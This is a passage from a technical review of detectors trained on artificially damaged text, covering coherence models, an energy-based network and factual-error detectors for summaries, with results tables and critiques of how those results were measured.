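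In a final experiment, the models learned to choose the next message in a conversation from 100 candidates. On technical-support chats, the unified model scored the right message above a wrong one 74.5% of the time, but it ranked the right message first in only 3.5% of conversations. At that pairwise accuracy, about 25 of the 99 wrong messages outscore the right one on average. Best-of-N also keeps only the top-scoring candidate, so a detector that usually ranks pairs correctly may still pick badly from a large set.

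### What the high scorers had learned

In *Analyzing Neural Discourse Coherence Models*, Farag, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) examined what models learn from shuffled articles. They trained eight models, which scored between 74.1% and 97.1% on the sentence-order test, and then tested them on pairs of sentences corrupted in other ways.

Some pairs came from the openings of short stories. In the first sentence of one, Jasmine cannot play the guitar, and in the second she asks her father to take her to a class. When Farag and colleagues swapped the two sentences, the models preferred the original 69% to 85% of the time. When they replaced the second sentence with one from another story ("May thought her milk was no good"), seven of the eight models scored between 48.5% and 54.5%. Two people who judged a sample of these pairs averaged 94.5%.

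The team also manually altered 30 pairs of sentences from business news. In one, firms had to fill in "cups" instead of "forms" for each load they imported. The same seven models scored between 47% and 63% on such word changes, and between 53% and 70% when a pronoun no longer referred to anything in the sentence before.

The models had learned something about sentence order. A swapped pair usually begins with a pronoun, which newspaper articles almost never do, so a model could detect the swap from the first word alone. To rule this out, Farag and colleagues put a phrase such as "More specifically" in front of the pronoun. The models still preferred the original 77% to 97% of the time.

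The eighth model did much better on meaning. It is a variant of Xu and colleagues' model that represents each sentence by averaging word vectors from BERT, a language model trained on general text. It scored 71% on replaced sentences and 80% (24 of 30 pairs) on changed words. Another BERT-based model scored 47% (14 of 30) on the same changed-word pairs, but the sentence-order test hardly separated the two models. The eighth model scored 97.1% on that test, only one point higher than the other.

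Farag and colleagues trained a small extra layer on top of each model with examples of replaced sentences. The eighth model rose to 94.8%, but the other seven reached only 51% to 69%. Most had apparently not kept the information that the extra layer needed, so these better negative examples helped them little. The researchers suspect that training on sentence order had made some models lose linguistic information. The eighth model keeps BERT's vectors fixed during training, which fits that idea, but its design also differs from the others in other ways.

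### Harder tests and better negatives

By 2021, the best scores on the original test were close to perfect. In *Can Transformer Models Measure Coherence In Text?*, Laban, Dai and colleagues (2021) trained RoBERTa, a standard language model, for ten minutes on shuffled Wall Street Journal articles, and it scored a record 97.8%. They argued that it had most likely learned to recognise shuffled text rather than to judge coherence.

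Their solution was to use the test only on models that have never trained on shuffled text. GPT-2, an ordinary left-to-right language model, can be tested by checking which version it assigns a higher probability. The medium-sized GPT-2 scored 91.2% on the Wall Street Journal articles this way. To make the test harder, the team kept sentences together in blocks and shuffled the blocks. As the blocks grew from one sentence to five, GPT-2's average over three kinds of text fell from 94.5% to 77.9%. On Reddit posts it fell to 53.8%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. People stayed at about 95% on the Wall Street Journal articles, the only texts they judged.

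Laban and colleagues did not test RoBERTa on machine-written text, so their argument that it had learned only shuffling is an inference. Jwalapuram, Joty and Lin (2021), in *Rethinking Self-Supervision Objectives for Generalizable Coherence Modeling*, found that training on shuffled text can carry over somewhat to machine-written text. They tested another language model, XLNet, on pairs of machine-written summaries that people had rated for coherence.

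| Training on shuffled articles | Shuffled articles | Machine-written summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring layer only | 71.7% | 54.9% |
| Whole model | 98.2% | 64.8% |
| Whole model, more and harder negatives | 98.6% | 67.2% |

Training the whole model on shuffled articles raised accuracy on real summaries by ten points, so it learned more than how to spot shuffling. For the last row, the model was trained on the five of 50 shuffled copies of each article that it currently rated most coherent. This added another 2.4 points on summaries but barely changed accuracy on shuffled articles. The best version was still 31 points less accurate on summaries than on shuffled articles.

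Jwalapuram and colleagues also compared two ways of corrupting the same CNN articles. A model trained on shuffled sentences ranked 66.6% of summary pairs correctly, against 57.9% for one trained to detect a sentence from another article. On stories written by language models, the second model's scores matched human judgments slightly better (0.50 against 0.48). The researchers suggest that summaries of one article have similar content and differ more in order, whereas stories by different language models differ more in content. If so, the best corruption to train on depends on which generator's text the model will judge.

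Other evidence on the sentence-order test is mixed. In *How to Find Strong Summary Coherence Measures?* (2022), most of the measures that best matched people's ratings of machine-written summaries also recognised shuffled summaries, and one of them had been trained on shuffled text. But some measures that recognised shuffled summaries just as well matched the ratings little better than chance. For long summaries of stories, *SNaC* (2022) found that detectors trained on labelled errors in machine-written summaries outperformed those trained on artificial coherence errors.

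### A network trained on six kinds of damage

*Energy-Based Constraint Networks* (Shinde, 2026) argues that a model trained on many kinds of damaged text learns what the kinds of damage have in common. It describes a detector that gives each text an energy, which is low for coherent text and high for damaged text.

BERT first converts a paragraph into a series of vectors, one for every eight tokens, and stays fixed throughout. A smaller network with 7.4 million adjustable parameters reads the series and assigns an energy to each position. The energy of the whole paragraph is

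E = average energy + 0.3 × highest energy

The second term lets a single bad passage raise the total. For each pair of an original paragraph and its damaged copy, training minimises

loss = E(original)² + max(0, 5 − E(damaged))²

This pushes the energy of the original towards 0 and that of the copy up to at least 5.

Shinde trained the network on 50,000 Wikipedia paragraphs with six kinds of damage: shuffled sentences, negated statements, swapped names, shifted tenses, pronouns that no longer match, and sentences spliced in from another topic. The test used 100 paragraphs for each kind. The network ranked original and damaged paragraphs correctly 93.4% of the time for the six trained kinds and 87.2% for nine new kinds, such as changed numbers and wrong job titles. (The paper's results for the individual kinds average about 95% and 86%, so they do not quite match these totals.)

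The paper also gives an overall validation accuracy of 78.8% for the trained kinds of corruption, averaged over five training runs. This is lower than the 93.4% mostly because it includes silent failures, in which the corruption program returns the paragraph unchanged. The two identical texts then get the same energy, so the supposedly damaged one cannot score higher. The 93.4% excludes these pairs.

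| Kind of damage | Silent failures | Accuracy without them | Validation accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shifted tense | 48% | 100% | 60% |
| Mismatched pronoun | 32% | 100% | 66% |
| Swapped name | 9% | 90% | 81% |
| Negated statement | 1% | 99% | 93% |
| Spliced topic | 0% | 98% | 86% |
| Shuffled sentences | 0% | 87% | 86% |

Counting every silent failure as a mistake would lower the test accuracy to about 81%, close to the validation figure. Silent failures cannot explain the result for spliced topics, where the program always changed the text but accuracy was 98% in one test and 86% in the other. A gap that large is unlikely to be chance, and the paper does not explain it.

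Leaving out unchanged paragraphs is reasonable when measuring a detector, because they contain no damage to find, but they are more of a problem in training. If corruption also left some training paragraphs unchanged, the network had to give the same paragraph an energy of both 0 and at least 5. The loss for such a pair is smallest at 2.5, so these pairs would raise the energy of good text.

Mixing the two ways of counting also distorts a comparison in the paper. Shinde writes that replacing a smaller language model, MiniLM, with BERT raised accuracy from 54.5% to 93.4% with the same amount of training data. But the 54.5% is MiniLM's validation accuracy after training on only 2,000 paragraphs. When both models were trained on 50,000 paragraphs, validation accuracy was 62.8% for MiniLM and 78.7% for BERT.

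### Repeated sentences

The network did worst on paragraphs with a repeated sentence. It gave the damaged copy a higher energy only 44% of the time, which on 100 paragraphs is no different from guessing. Shinde attributes this to the repeated sentence being well formed and on topic, which leaves little sign of the error in BERT's vectors.

Text generators are known to repeat themselves. *Synthetic bootstrapped pretraining* (2025) describes repetition as a common failure of small language models and reports it in the output of a 3-billion-parameter model. Barzilay and Lapata saw it in poor summaries in 2008.

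This weakness is hard to see in the 87.2% average because the nine new kinds of damage count about equally in it, while a generator makes some kinds of error more often than others. The network averages about 91% on the other eight kinds, so if half of a generator's errors were repetitions, the network's accuracy on all that generator's errors would be about 68%.

### The case for general coherence

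Shinde's main argument rests on how damaging a paragraph shifts the network's internal representation of it. Shinde measured the average direction of this shift for each of the 15 kinds of damage. For 12 of them the directions are close, with a cosine similarity between 0.76 and 0.98 (1 means the same direction). Repetition is the clear outlier, with a similarity of 0.24 or below to every other kind. Shinde concludes that the network has learned a general boundary between coherent and incoherent text, which most kinds of damage cross but repetition does not.

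This fits the results, but a shared direction could also indicate that a text differs from an original Wikipedia paragraph, because all 15 kinds are edits that a program makes to such paragraphs. Training also encourages a shared direction, because the network has to reduce everything it detects to a single number. Several of the new kinds also closely resemble trained ones. For example, replacing a description of a person shifts the representation in almost the same direction as swapping a name (similarity 0.98).

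One of the strongest results may depend on how the program makes the edit. The network detected every wrong job title, although its training data contained none. In Shinde's example, the program inserts "The captain noted that" into a paragraph about a wing commander, so the network may be responding to the wrong title or just to an inserted phrase. Inserting "The wing commander noted that" would help to distinguish these explanations, but the text experiments include no harmless edits of this kind.

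*Coherence-Aware Distributional Evaluation of Open-Ended Text Generation* (2026), which presents another measure of coherence, does include such a check. Its measure did not flag harmless paraphrases as damage. It also detected 11 of 12 conditions when a different language model made the damaging edits, compared with 10 of 12 for the original editor, so it was not relying on patterns specific to one model's edits. The errors are still artificial, but the checks rule out two of the simpler ways the measure could have detected them.

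The best evidence for and against Shinde's argument is in the half of the paper about images. Shinde trained the same kind of network on pictures of faces with artificial damage, such as patches with the wrong texture, and tested it on real deepfakes. Without any deepfakes in training, the network reached an AUROC of 85% on one set of face swaps, 70% on a second collection, and 49%, no better than chance, on NeuralTextures, which alters faces differently. Training on real deepfakes instead raised these figures to 96%, 82% and 80%.

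Artificial damage can therefore teach a detector to find errors that a real generator makes. But Shinde notes that a patch with the wrong texture resembles the edge of a swapped face, and the detector lost this ability on NeuralTextures. A general coherence detector should not depend so much on this resemblance. Shinde also acknowledges having no theory to predict which unseen faults the network will catch. The paper has no comparable test for text, since all 15 kinds of textual damage are artificial.

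### Energy as a training penalty

Shinde did use the text network to guide a generator, Pythia-160m, a small left-to-right language model with about 160 million parameters. During further training, the loss became

total loss = prediction loss + λ × energy

where the weight λ starts small and grows. A small connecting network, called the bridge, translates Pythia's internal vectors into the form that the energy network expects. After this training, the energy of Pythia's output was 1.64 lower than without the penalty, and its perplexity was 0.05% higher (worse).

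The paper reports no other measure of the output, such as human ratings, a count of repeated sentences or a comparison on another benchmark, so the experiment does not show whether the text improved.

Lower energy is not enough to show that Pythia's text improved, because the training was designed to reduce energy. The network's score reflects the difference between Wikipedia paragraphs and damaged copies of them (p/q), not the difference between good text and Pythia's usual output (p/g). Pythia could lower its energy by making fewer real mistakes, but also by changing its topic or style, since Shinde notes that energies are not fully comparable across topics. It could also repeat itself without being penalised, because a repeated sentence lowered the energy very slightly on average.

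The bridge can also lower the energy without changing the text's quality. If it discards information about the text, the energy network may score its output as coherent whatever Pythia writes. Shinde had to add another loss to stop the bridge from collapsing, and other measures to keep its output similar to BERT's vectors.

The size of the drop is also hard to interpret. In the text tests, the largest average gap between damaged and original paragraphs was 0.69, for spliced topics. If the energies are on the same scale, the penalty lowered the energy of Pythia's output by more than twice that. The text may have improved greatly, or it may have become unlike anything the network was trained on, in which case the network's scores mean little. The energy of real paragraphs under the same conditions would help distinguish these possibilities, but the paper does not report it.

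Perplexity does not show whether the penalty improves generated text either, because it measures how well a model predicts existing text. The 0.05% rise shows that the penalty barely harmed Pythia's predictions. But when Pythia continues its own text, it can fall into repetition that a test on existing text would not reveal.

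## Factual-error detectors for summaries

A factual-error detector for summaries checks whether an article supports everything in its summary. The main experiments date from 2019 to 2023 and used summarisers that are now obsolete. Together, they cover the detectors' accuracy on artificial errors, their accuracy on real summaries and their effect on a summariser's output.

### FactCC

Kryściński and colleagues trained FactCC, a detector based on BERT, on the million examples from their corruption program. Each example pairs a whole news article with one sentence taken from it. When the program swaps a name or number, it takes the replacement from the same article. It can replace a person with a place, and in one example it changed a football coach's name to "Bordeaux".

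The program also alters accurate sentences, so that the detector cannot succeed by flagging every altered sentence. It translates some of them into another language and back, which changes the wording but usually keeps the meaning. It also repeats or deletes random words in both accurate and inaccurate sentences, because real summarisers make such mistakes.

FactCC had a balanced accuracy of 74% on 503 sentences from real summaries, the same set that Cao and colleagues later used for their corrector. Versions of BERT trained on two large collections of human-written claims scored about 52%. Training on artificial errors in news text therefore worked much better than training on human-written examples from elsewhere. Most of FactCC's mistakes involved violations of common sense, which people notice easily but are hard to produce by rule. FactCC also checks one summary sentence at a time, so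 it cannot catch errors that depend on how two sentences relate to each other.

### Accuracy on real summaries

Goyal and Durrett tested this approach on two collections, CNN/Daily Mail and XSum. For each, they made one training set with FactCC's changes and another with the low-ranked paraphrases described earlier. Each set had 40,000 to 50,000 examples.

They trained three detectors on each set. One judges the summary as a whole. The other two judge each grammatical link between two words, such as a verb and its object, and reject the summary if the article doesn't support every link. For example, in a summary that mentions seven games and an arrest, the article may support the link between "seven" and "games" but not the link between "arrested" and "games". One of these two detectors learns from a label for every link, and the other from a single label for the whole summary.

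| Detector | Artificial errors | CNN/Daily Mail, held-out | CNN/Daily Mail, real | XSum, held-out | XSum, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole summary | FactCC's changes | 96.4% | 72.3% | 96.1% | 50.9% |
| Links | FactCC's changes | 95.4% | 76.7% | 94.3% | 51.2% |
| Links, summary labels | FactCC's changes | 94.8% | 75.2% | 95.3% | 53.6% |
| Whole summary | Paraphrases | 91.2% | 64.4% | 97.9% | 54.2% |
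| Links | Paraphrases | 97.3% | 72.1% | 97.1% | 53.0% |
| Links, summary labels | Paraphrases | 97.8% | 71.1% | 95.9% | 51.6% |

The "real" columns give balanced accuracy on human-labelled summaries. On XSum, every detector performed close to chance, although each had a held-out accuracy of at least 94%. A balanced accuracy of 54.2% means recall is only about eight percentage points higher than the false-alarm rate, so rejecting the flagged summaries would barely reduce the share of faulty ones.

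Goyal and Durrett also tested the CNN/Daily Mail detectors at intervals during training. Accuracy on held-out artificial errors rose steadily, while accuracy on real summaries went up and down, especially for detectors trained on FactCC's changes. Further training on artificial errors therefore did not reliably improve a detector's performance on real ones.

The best results also depend on how the detectors were selected. Kryściński and colleagues, like Goyal and Durrett, saved several versions of each CNN/Daily Mail detector and used human-labelled summaries to choose the best one. A developer with only artificial errors could not choose this way, and might end up with a version from one of the low points.

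### The errors that summarisers make

To explain the gap, Goyal and Durrett sorted errors by the part of the sentence they affect:

- names, dates and quantities;
- events, such as who did what;
- other noun phrases;
- remaining faults, such as repeated words or bad grammar.

They also divided the first three groups into intrinsic errors, which garble information from the article, and extrinsic errors, which add information that the article lacks. One of their examples is an article about a court case between Apple and Australia's consumer watchdog. A summary that mentions "Paul Telstra" contains an intrinsic error, because it merges Apple's lawyer, Paul Anastassiou, with the phone company Telstra. A summary in which the lawyer holds a press conference contains an extrinsic error, because the article mentions no press conference.

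In 100 XSum summaries written by BART, a leading summariser at the time, 60% of the errors were extrinsic. In the CNN/Daily Mail summaries, most errors were intrinsic and concerned events, often because the summariser had shortened or merged sentences. In one summary, two boys from Delaware were in critical condition "at the U.S. Virgin Islands", but they were actually in hospital after a trip there.

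FactCC's program produces these errors in very different proportions. It takes replacement names and numbers from the article, so its swaps contain no invented ones for a detector to learn from. Almost all of its event errors come from pronoun swaps. On XSum, most of the summariser's errors are of types that the program covers poorly.

The training examples labelled as sound probably made the problem worse on XSum. They were XSum's own reference summaries, which are often unreliable, so a detector trained on them learns to accept the kind of error that XSum summarisers make most often.

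Later studies found different mixtures of errors. *CLIFF* (Cao and Wang, 2021) found that extrinsic errors were the more common type on both collections in summaries by BART and PEGASUS, a newer summariser. On XSum, 44.0% of PEGASUS's summaries had at least one extrinsic error. *On Improving Summarization Factual Consistency from Natural Language Feedback* (Liu, Deb and colleagues, 2022) reported 58.8% for the same model and collection. The figures may differ partly because Cao and Wang did not count added information that Wikipedia confirmed. Corruptions designed around one summariser's errors, or one definition of an error, may therefore suit another poorly.

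### Training on human labels

Goyal and Durrett then trained their detectors on 2,000 XSum summaries in which people had marked the unsupported words. The link-based detector reached a balanced accuracy of 78.7% on XSum, compared with 54.2% for the best detector trained on artificial errors. When trained with a single label for each summary instead of word-level marks, the link-based detector scored 70.9% and the whole-summary detector 65.6%.

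On CNN/Daily Mail, however, the best detector trained on these labels of real errors scored 55.9%, while the best one trained on artificial errors scored 76.7%. Each kind of training data worked better when its errors were closer to those the detector had to find.

Human labels did carry over between summarisers trained on the same collection. For each of four XSum summarisers, Goyal and Durrett trained one detector with some of that summariser's outputs and another with none. The two detectors' accuracies were always within three percentage points of each other, and the detector trained without the summariser's outputs was more accurate in three of the four cases. Negatives can come from another generator that makes similar mistakes.

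Goyal and Durrett cleaned XSum's training data with a detector trained on human annotations. In a test, the detector found 83.9% of the unsupported words, but 38% of the words it flagged were actually supported. They then trained BART on 50,000 of the cleaned examples, and seven people rated its summaries of 50 articles as factual or not. Of these ratings, 46.5% were "factual", compared with 37.4% for ordinary training and 39.1% for an existing method of handling noisy training data.

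The detector also flagged fewer of the new summaries, 61.4%, down from 74.0%. This is weaker evidence than the human ratings, because the same detector had chosen which words to skip. Goyal and Durrett did not repeat the experiment with a detector trained on artificial errors.

Liu and colleagues used human feedback more directly, by having people correct PEGASUS's summaries and explain the corrections, then training an editing model on 1,000 annotated examples. On QAFactEval, an automatic measure of factual accuracy, the summaries it edited scored 2.25, compared with 2.03 for the originals and 2.55 for the versions corrected by people. The model outscored five earlier systems on this measure, including Cao and Wang's, although those systems had much more training data.

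### Choosing the best of several summaries

Other researchers have used detectors to choose among a summariser's outputs. *Ranking Generated Summaries by Correctness* (Falke, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2019) uses entailment models, which estimate the probability that one sentence follows from another. These models learn from sentence pairs written by people rather than from corrupted text. Like artificial errors, though, the pairs do not come from the summariser.

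For each sentence of a summary, the system finds the article sentence that best supports it. The summary's score is the average of these probabilities:

score = average over summary sentences of (highest entailment probability from any article sentence)

Falke and colleagues applied five models to 107 articles. Each article had five candidate summaries, with at least one correct and one faulty. The summariser's own first choice was faulty for 42.1% of the articles. The researchers also tested how often each model preferred a correct sentence to a faulty one about the same thing.

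| Entailment model | Accuracy on sentence pairs like its training data | Preferred the correct summary sentence | Faulty first choices after re-ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decomposable attention | 86.4% | 57.4% | 51.4% |
| Shortcut-stacked encoder | 73.7% | 62.7% | 45.8% |
| ESIM | 88.5% | 67.6% | 39.3% |
| InferSent | 70.3% | 58.7% | 38.3% |
| BERT | 83.6% | 64.1% | 28.0% |

(The first column combines two tests: one for decomposable attention and ESIM, and another for the other three.)

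All five models preferred the correct sentence more than half the time, but using two of them to choose summaries increased the share of faulty ones. ESIM compared sentences most accurately but reduced that share by less than three percentage points, while BERT reduced it by 14. Accuracy on real errors therefore did not reliably predict the effect on output, even with the same summariser and collection of articles.

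The models also made mistakes that a person would notice immediately. One article reported that a house built for a former Australian prime minister had opened for inspection a day after his death. A generated summary said that "the home was built for inspection". Every model whose score Falke and colleagues show gave a probability of at least 96% that the article entailed this sentence. Entailment models often rely on shared words, and almost all the words in this sentence come from the article.

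Falke and colleagues then used ESIM on 100 new articles, this time choosing from 100 candidates for each. The share of faulty summaries rose from 26% to 29%, because re-ranking fixed 11 summaries and spoiled 14. A difference that small could be due to chance, but a detector choosing from 100 candidates is also more likely to find one that it wrongly rates highly. BERT was not available for this test.

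*FALSESUM* (Utama, Bambrick and colleagues, 2022) later used the same 107 articles to test detectors trained partly on artificial errors. One was a RoBERTa model trained on human-written entailment pairs and 100,000 of FactCC's examples. The summary it ranked first was faulty for 32.7% of the articles, compared with 42.1% for the summariser's own first choice. A RoBERTa model trained without artificial errors did about as well (32.0%) when it compared the summary with the article piece by piece, but much worse (48.6%) when it read the whole article at once. FactCC's examples may therefore have helped mainly by giving the model practice with long articles.

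### Re-ranking with FactCC

Cao and Wang come closest to making the missing comparison. They used FactCC to choose among candidate summaries from BART and PEGASUS, then scored the chosen summaries with both FactCC itself and QuestEval, which generates questions from the article and the summary and checks whether the answers from the two match. Higher scores are better on both measures.

| Summariser and collection | FactCC before | FactCC after | QuestEval before | QuestEval after |
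|---|---|---|---|---|
| BART, XSum | 23.92 | 38.45 | 33.09 | 32.95 |
| PEGASUS, XSum | 25.48 | 41.90 | 32.50 | 32.42 |
| BART, CNN/Daily Mail | 49.07 | 49.84 | 50.94 | 51.02 |
| PEGASUS, CNN/Daily Mail | 44.44 | 61.04 | 50.21 | 50.15 |

FactCC's score rose sharply in three of the four cases, while QuestEval's hardly changed. When Cao and Wang read the chosen summaries, they found that FactCC sometimes favoured ones that contained peculiar words but were no more accurate.

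The human ratings were more favourable. Three judges compared BART's re-ranked summaries with its usual ones for 100 articles each from XSum and CNN/Daily Mail. On XSum, they rated the re-ranked summary more factual in 23.7% of comparisons and less factual in 4.7%. On CNN/Daily Mail, the figures were 4.7% and 0.7%, and almost all the rest were ties.

This result is surprising because detectors trained on FactCC's kind of error performed close to chance on XSum and much better on CNN/Daily Mail. One possible reason is that choosing between two summaries of the same article is easier than judging summaries of different articles against a single threshold. FactCC may also have given higher scores to summaries that made fewer claims, since the judges rated the re-ranked XSum summaries less informative in 12.3% of comparisons and more informative in only 3.3%. On CNN/Daily Mail, BART's candidates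 may have been too similar for the choice to matter, since re-ranking raised even FactCC's own score by less than one point.

The ratings show that a detector trained on artificial errors can improve summaries, even where classification tests suggest it is nearly useless. The detector's own score is a poor measure of that improvement. On XSum, it rose by more than 14 points for BART, but most of the rated comparisons were ties.

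Cao and Wang also tested Cao and colleagues' corrector, which made almost no difference to BART's summaries on either collection. On PEGASUS's CNN/Daily Mail summaries, it lowered the QuestEval score from 50.21 to 49.48 and the FactCC score from 44.44 to 32.96.

### Training a summariser on faulty examples

Cao and Wang mainly aimed to train summarisers directly on faulty summaries, without a separate detector. Their method, contrastive learning, teaches a summariser to represent correct summaries of an article similarly to each other and differently from faulty ones. Researchers can therefore compare kinds of faulty summaries by their effect on the summariser's output.

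One reference summary describes a short-eared owl found emaciated in Flintshire. Replacing "Flintshire" with another name from the article gives "Bettisfield". A language model that fills the gap without seeing the article writes "a field in South Yorkshire", an extrinsic error. The summariser's own output described "an injured golden owl found in a former coal mine in Lancashire". Cao and Wang collected outputs like this by keeping summaries in which the summariser had assigned a low probability to a name or number, a sign that the detail might be invented.

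These are the QuestEval scores for five of the kinds of negatives they tried:

| Negatives | BART, XSum | PEGASUS, XSum | BART, CNN/Daily Mail | PEGASUS, CNN/Daily Mail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary training) | 33.09 | 32.50 | 50.94 | 50.21 |
| Summaries of other articles | 33.18 | 32.64 | 50.99 | 51.03 |
| FactCC's examples | 33.15 | 32.96 | 51.02 | 51.00 |
| Swapped names of the same type | 33.30 | 33.09 | 51.05 | 51.16 |
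| Gaps filled by a language model | 33.32 | 33.09 | 50.98 | 51.13 |
| Summariser's own outputs | 33.35 | 33.21 | 51.05 | 50.85 |

The summariser's own outputs gave the best results on XSum, but these were only slightly better than the results from swapped names. For PEGASUS on CNN/Daily Mail, they gave the worst result of the five. Even summaries of other articles, which contain no subtle errors, produced most of the gain on CNN/Daily Mail. The QuestEval results therefore give little support to the idea that natural errors are much better than artificial ones for this kind of training.

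Human judges saw a larger difference on XSum, though their comparison did not include negatives made by swapping names. When the negatives were BART's own outputs, judges rated its summaries more factual than those from ordinary training in 31.3% of comparisons and less factual in 7.0%. When the negatives were summaries of other articles, the shares were 21.7% and 10.3%. On CNN/Daily Mail, the two kinds of negatives did about equally well.

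The training method mattered as much as the negatives. Unlikelihood training lowers the probability of every word in a faulty summary, including the many correct ones. When the negatives were summaries with swapped names, it reduced BART's QuestEval score on CNN/Daily Mail from 50.94 to 49.77, whereas contrastive learning with the same negatives raised it to 51.05. A poor result from artificial errors may therefore be due to the training method.

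QuestEval is also an imperfect measure of factuality. On XSum, a summariser released by Goyal and Durrett scored 32.25, below the 33.09 for a summariser trained in the ordinary way, although people had rated summaries from Goyal and Durrett's method as more factual.

### More realistic artificial errors

Utama and colleagues tried to make artificial errors that look more like those a summariser makes. Their system, Falsesum, breaks an article and its reference summary into pieces that describe who did what. It blanks out parts of the summary and trains a language model to fill them in from a shuffled list of the pieces. After training, Falsesum removes the correct pieces from the list, so the model has to fill the blanks with wrong pieces from the article or made-up text. For example, it turned "Two Pennsylvania judges plead guilty to federal fraud charges" into "Many of the children face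 federal fraud charges".

Utama and colleagues looked for traces of the corruption procedure by training detectors that saw the summary but not the article. Such a detector cannot check whether the article supports a claim, so it can only pick up on implausible statements, bad grammar or other signs of tampering. One detector still scored 82.2% on FactCC's examples, where guessing scores about 50%. Much of FactCC's held-out accuracy could therefore come from spotting odd sentences without comparing them with the article.

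On Falsesum's examples, the same test gave 69.4%, which suggests fewer traces but still some. Part of the reduction may come from summaries that were labelled faulty but contained no error, since no detector can tell these from sound summaries. When Utama and colleagues checked 200 supposedly faulty summaries, 14% of those meant to contain intrinsic errors and 19% of those meant to contain extrinsic ones were consistent with the article, sometimes because the generating model had guessed the original words.

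Falsesum's examples nevertheless produced better detectors than FactCC's. A detector trained on entailment data plus Falsesum's examples reached a balanced accuracy of 83.5% on FactCC's real summaries, compared with 73.9% for one trained on the same data plus FactCC's examples. The gains on two other sets of human-labelled summaries were smaller, at 1.6 and 5.1 percentage points. The FactCC-trained detector tended to accept any summary that copied most of its words from the article, and Falsesum's examples reduced this tendency.

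The better training examples also helped the detector choose summaries. The Falsesum detector ranked a faulty summary first for 27.1% of Falke and colleagues' 107 articles, compared with 32.7% for the FactCC version. The difference is about six articles, so the evidence that these examples improve output is weaker than the evidence that they improve detection.

### Labelling real summaries

Gekhman, Herzig and colleagues (2023), in *TrueTeacher*, used errors made by summarisers instead of artificial ones. They trained five summarisers of different sizes, used them to summarise CNN/Daily Mail articles, and used a large language model, FLAN-PaLM, to label whether each summary was consistent with its article. This produced 1.4 million labelled examples. Experts checked 100 of them and found 89 of the labels correct.

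To compare training methods fairly, Gekhman and colleagues trained the same 11-billion-parameter model on 100,000 examples from each. They tested it on collections of human-labelled summaries from several studies and grouped the results by collection.

| Training examples | AUROC on CNN/Daily Mail | AUROC on XSum |
|---|---|---|
| Human-written entailment pairs | 81.1% | 85.0% |
| FactCC | 81.2% | 65.1% |
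| Falsesum | 87.2% | 69.7% |
| TrueTeacher | 86.2% | 85.7% |

FactCC's and Falsesum's examples also come from CNN/Daily Mail articles. As training data, Falsesum's examples worked slightly better than real summaries on that collection, but much worse on XSum. These results are AUROC scores, so a badly placed threshold cannot explain the drop. Gekhman and colleagues attribute TrueTeacher's success on XSum to the variety of real summaries. But the models that wrote those summaries were trained on XSum, so although the XSum test's articles were new to TrueTeacher, its training examples probably resembled the test summaries in style and errors.

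A further experiment separated the effect of realistic errors from that of correct labels. Its detectors also trained on the human-written pairs, and the scores are averages over both collections. Detectors trained on Falsesum's examples scored 80.8%, which rose to 85.3% when FLAN-PaLM relabelled the same examples. Detectors trained on real summaries scored 86.4% with FLAN-PaLM's labels, and 85.5% when some labels were deliberately reversed to match Falsesum's estimated error rate.

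Correcting the labels closed about four-fifths of the gap between Falsesum and TrueTeacher, with no change to the artificial summaries. Corruption does not always make a text wrong. For example, Falsesum changed a fire engine "swallowed by sinkhole" to one "swallowed by water", but the article described the sinkhole as waterlogged. When a detector trained on artificial errors does poorly, the cause may be wrong labels, unrealistic errors or both, and wrong labels are easier to fix.

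The experiment measured only detection. It does not show whether the TrueTeacher detector would choose better summaries than the Falsesum one.

### Detectors for current models

More recent systems use strong language models to write the errors or the labels. *TrueBrief* (2026) uses one to write errors, as Erfanian and colleagues did for code. It replaces names in a good summary with related but false ones, then has a language model paraphrase some sentences and add subtle unsupported claims. It trains a small summariser to prefer the original to these damaged versions. *FaithLens* (2025) instead uses the reasoning model DeepSeek-V3.2-Think to label existing pairs of documents and claims and explain each label. It filters the results and trains a smaller detector on them.

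Scores for such detectors are hard to compare. Belikova and Rykov (2026), in *Mycelium*, argue that a score depends on both the detector and the test, because tests differ in where their errors come from, what counts as an error and how much text each label covers. The scoring rule can also change the result greatly. They scored one person's error markings, as if they were a detector's predictions, against everything that other people had marked in the same text. The average score was 0.07 under a rule that requires exact matches and 0.75 under one that accepts any span inside a marked region.

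Detectors' scores also depend on which summaries are used to test them. *FaithBench* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2024) contains human labels for 660 summaries by ten language models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The TrueTeacher detector had a balanced accuracy of 54.2% on them, close to guessing. But the team had deliberately picked articles whose summaries popular detectors, including TrueTeacher, disagreed about. GPT-4o, which was not specially trained as a detector, scored only 56.3%. The low scores therefore show that these summaries were hard to judge, and are little evidence about the effect of training on artificial errors. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025) reports higher scores on the same collection with a different way of prompting language models, up to 77.5% with Llama 3.3.

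Some recent detectors trained on artificial errors do find real ones. The detector in *HalluPeer* did so in peer reviews, but those errors were made by reviewers rather than a summariser. *HalluGen* (2025) tested a detector on the output of real image-restoration systems. Its AUROC was 73%, modestly lower than on artificial errors overall. On those, it was 91% for errors that contradicted the input image and 77% for errors that did not.

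Detectors trained on a language model's own errors can also work on text from other models. The detector in *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) was trained on GPT-4o-mini's answers to mathematics problems and also worked well on answers by Claude 3.5 Haiku and Qwen2.5-7B. It did less well on programming tasks, and the researchers concluded that the training data needed to cover more kinds of error.

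*Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025) reports similar transfer for detectors that read a language model's internal activity. Each detector learned from one model's outputs and also worked on text from other models. All of them did better on text from smaller models than from larger ones. The researchers suggest that a larger model may state true facts that the detector's smaller model does not know, so the detector cannot tell them from invented ones.

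## Detectors that choose which words a diffusion model rewrites

A masked diffusion model can revise a text while generating it, so a detector can choose individual words to rewrite instead of choosing between finished texts. Several teams have trained such detectors since 2024. Some used random words as negative examples, others used the generator's own errors, and one team trained the same detector both ways.

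### Why written words need revising

Without remasking, a mismatch such as "she sell" stays in the text and later words must fit around it. Ouyang, Hu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Training-Free Self-Correction for Multimodal Masked Diffusion Models* that an exact version of the process would change one word at a time and update its predictions after each change. Practical systems change many words at once because doing so is much faster.

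In *BackPlay*, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2026) measured how much accuracy a model loses by filling several words at once, using a version of LLaDA that they had fine-tuned on mathematics. The model solved 75.4% of the school-level word problems in GSM8K when it filled one word per step, but only 47.7% when it filled five.

### Remasking without a trained detector

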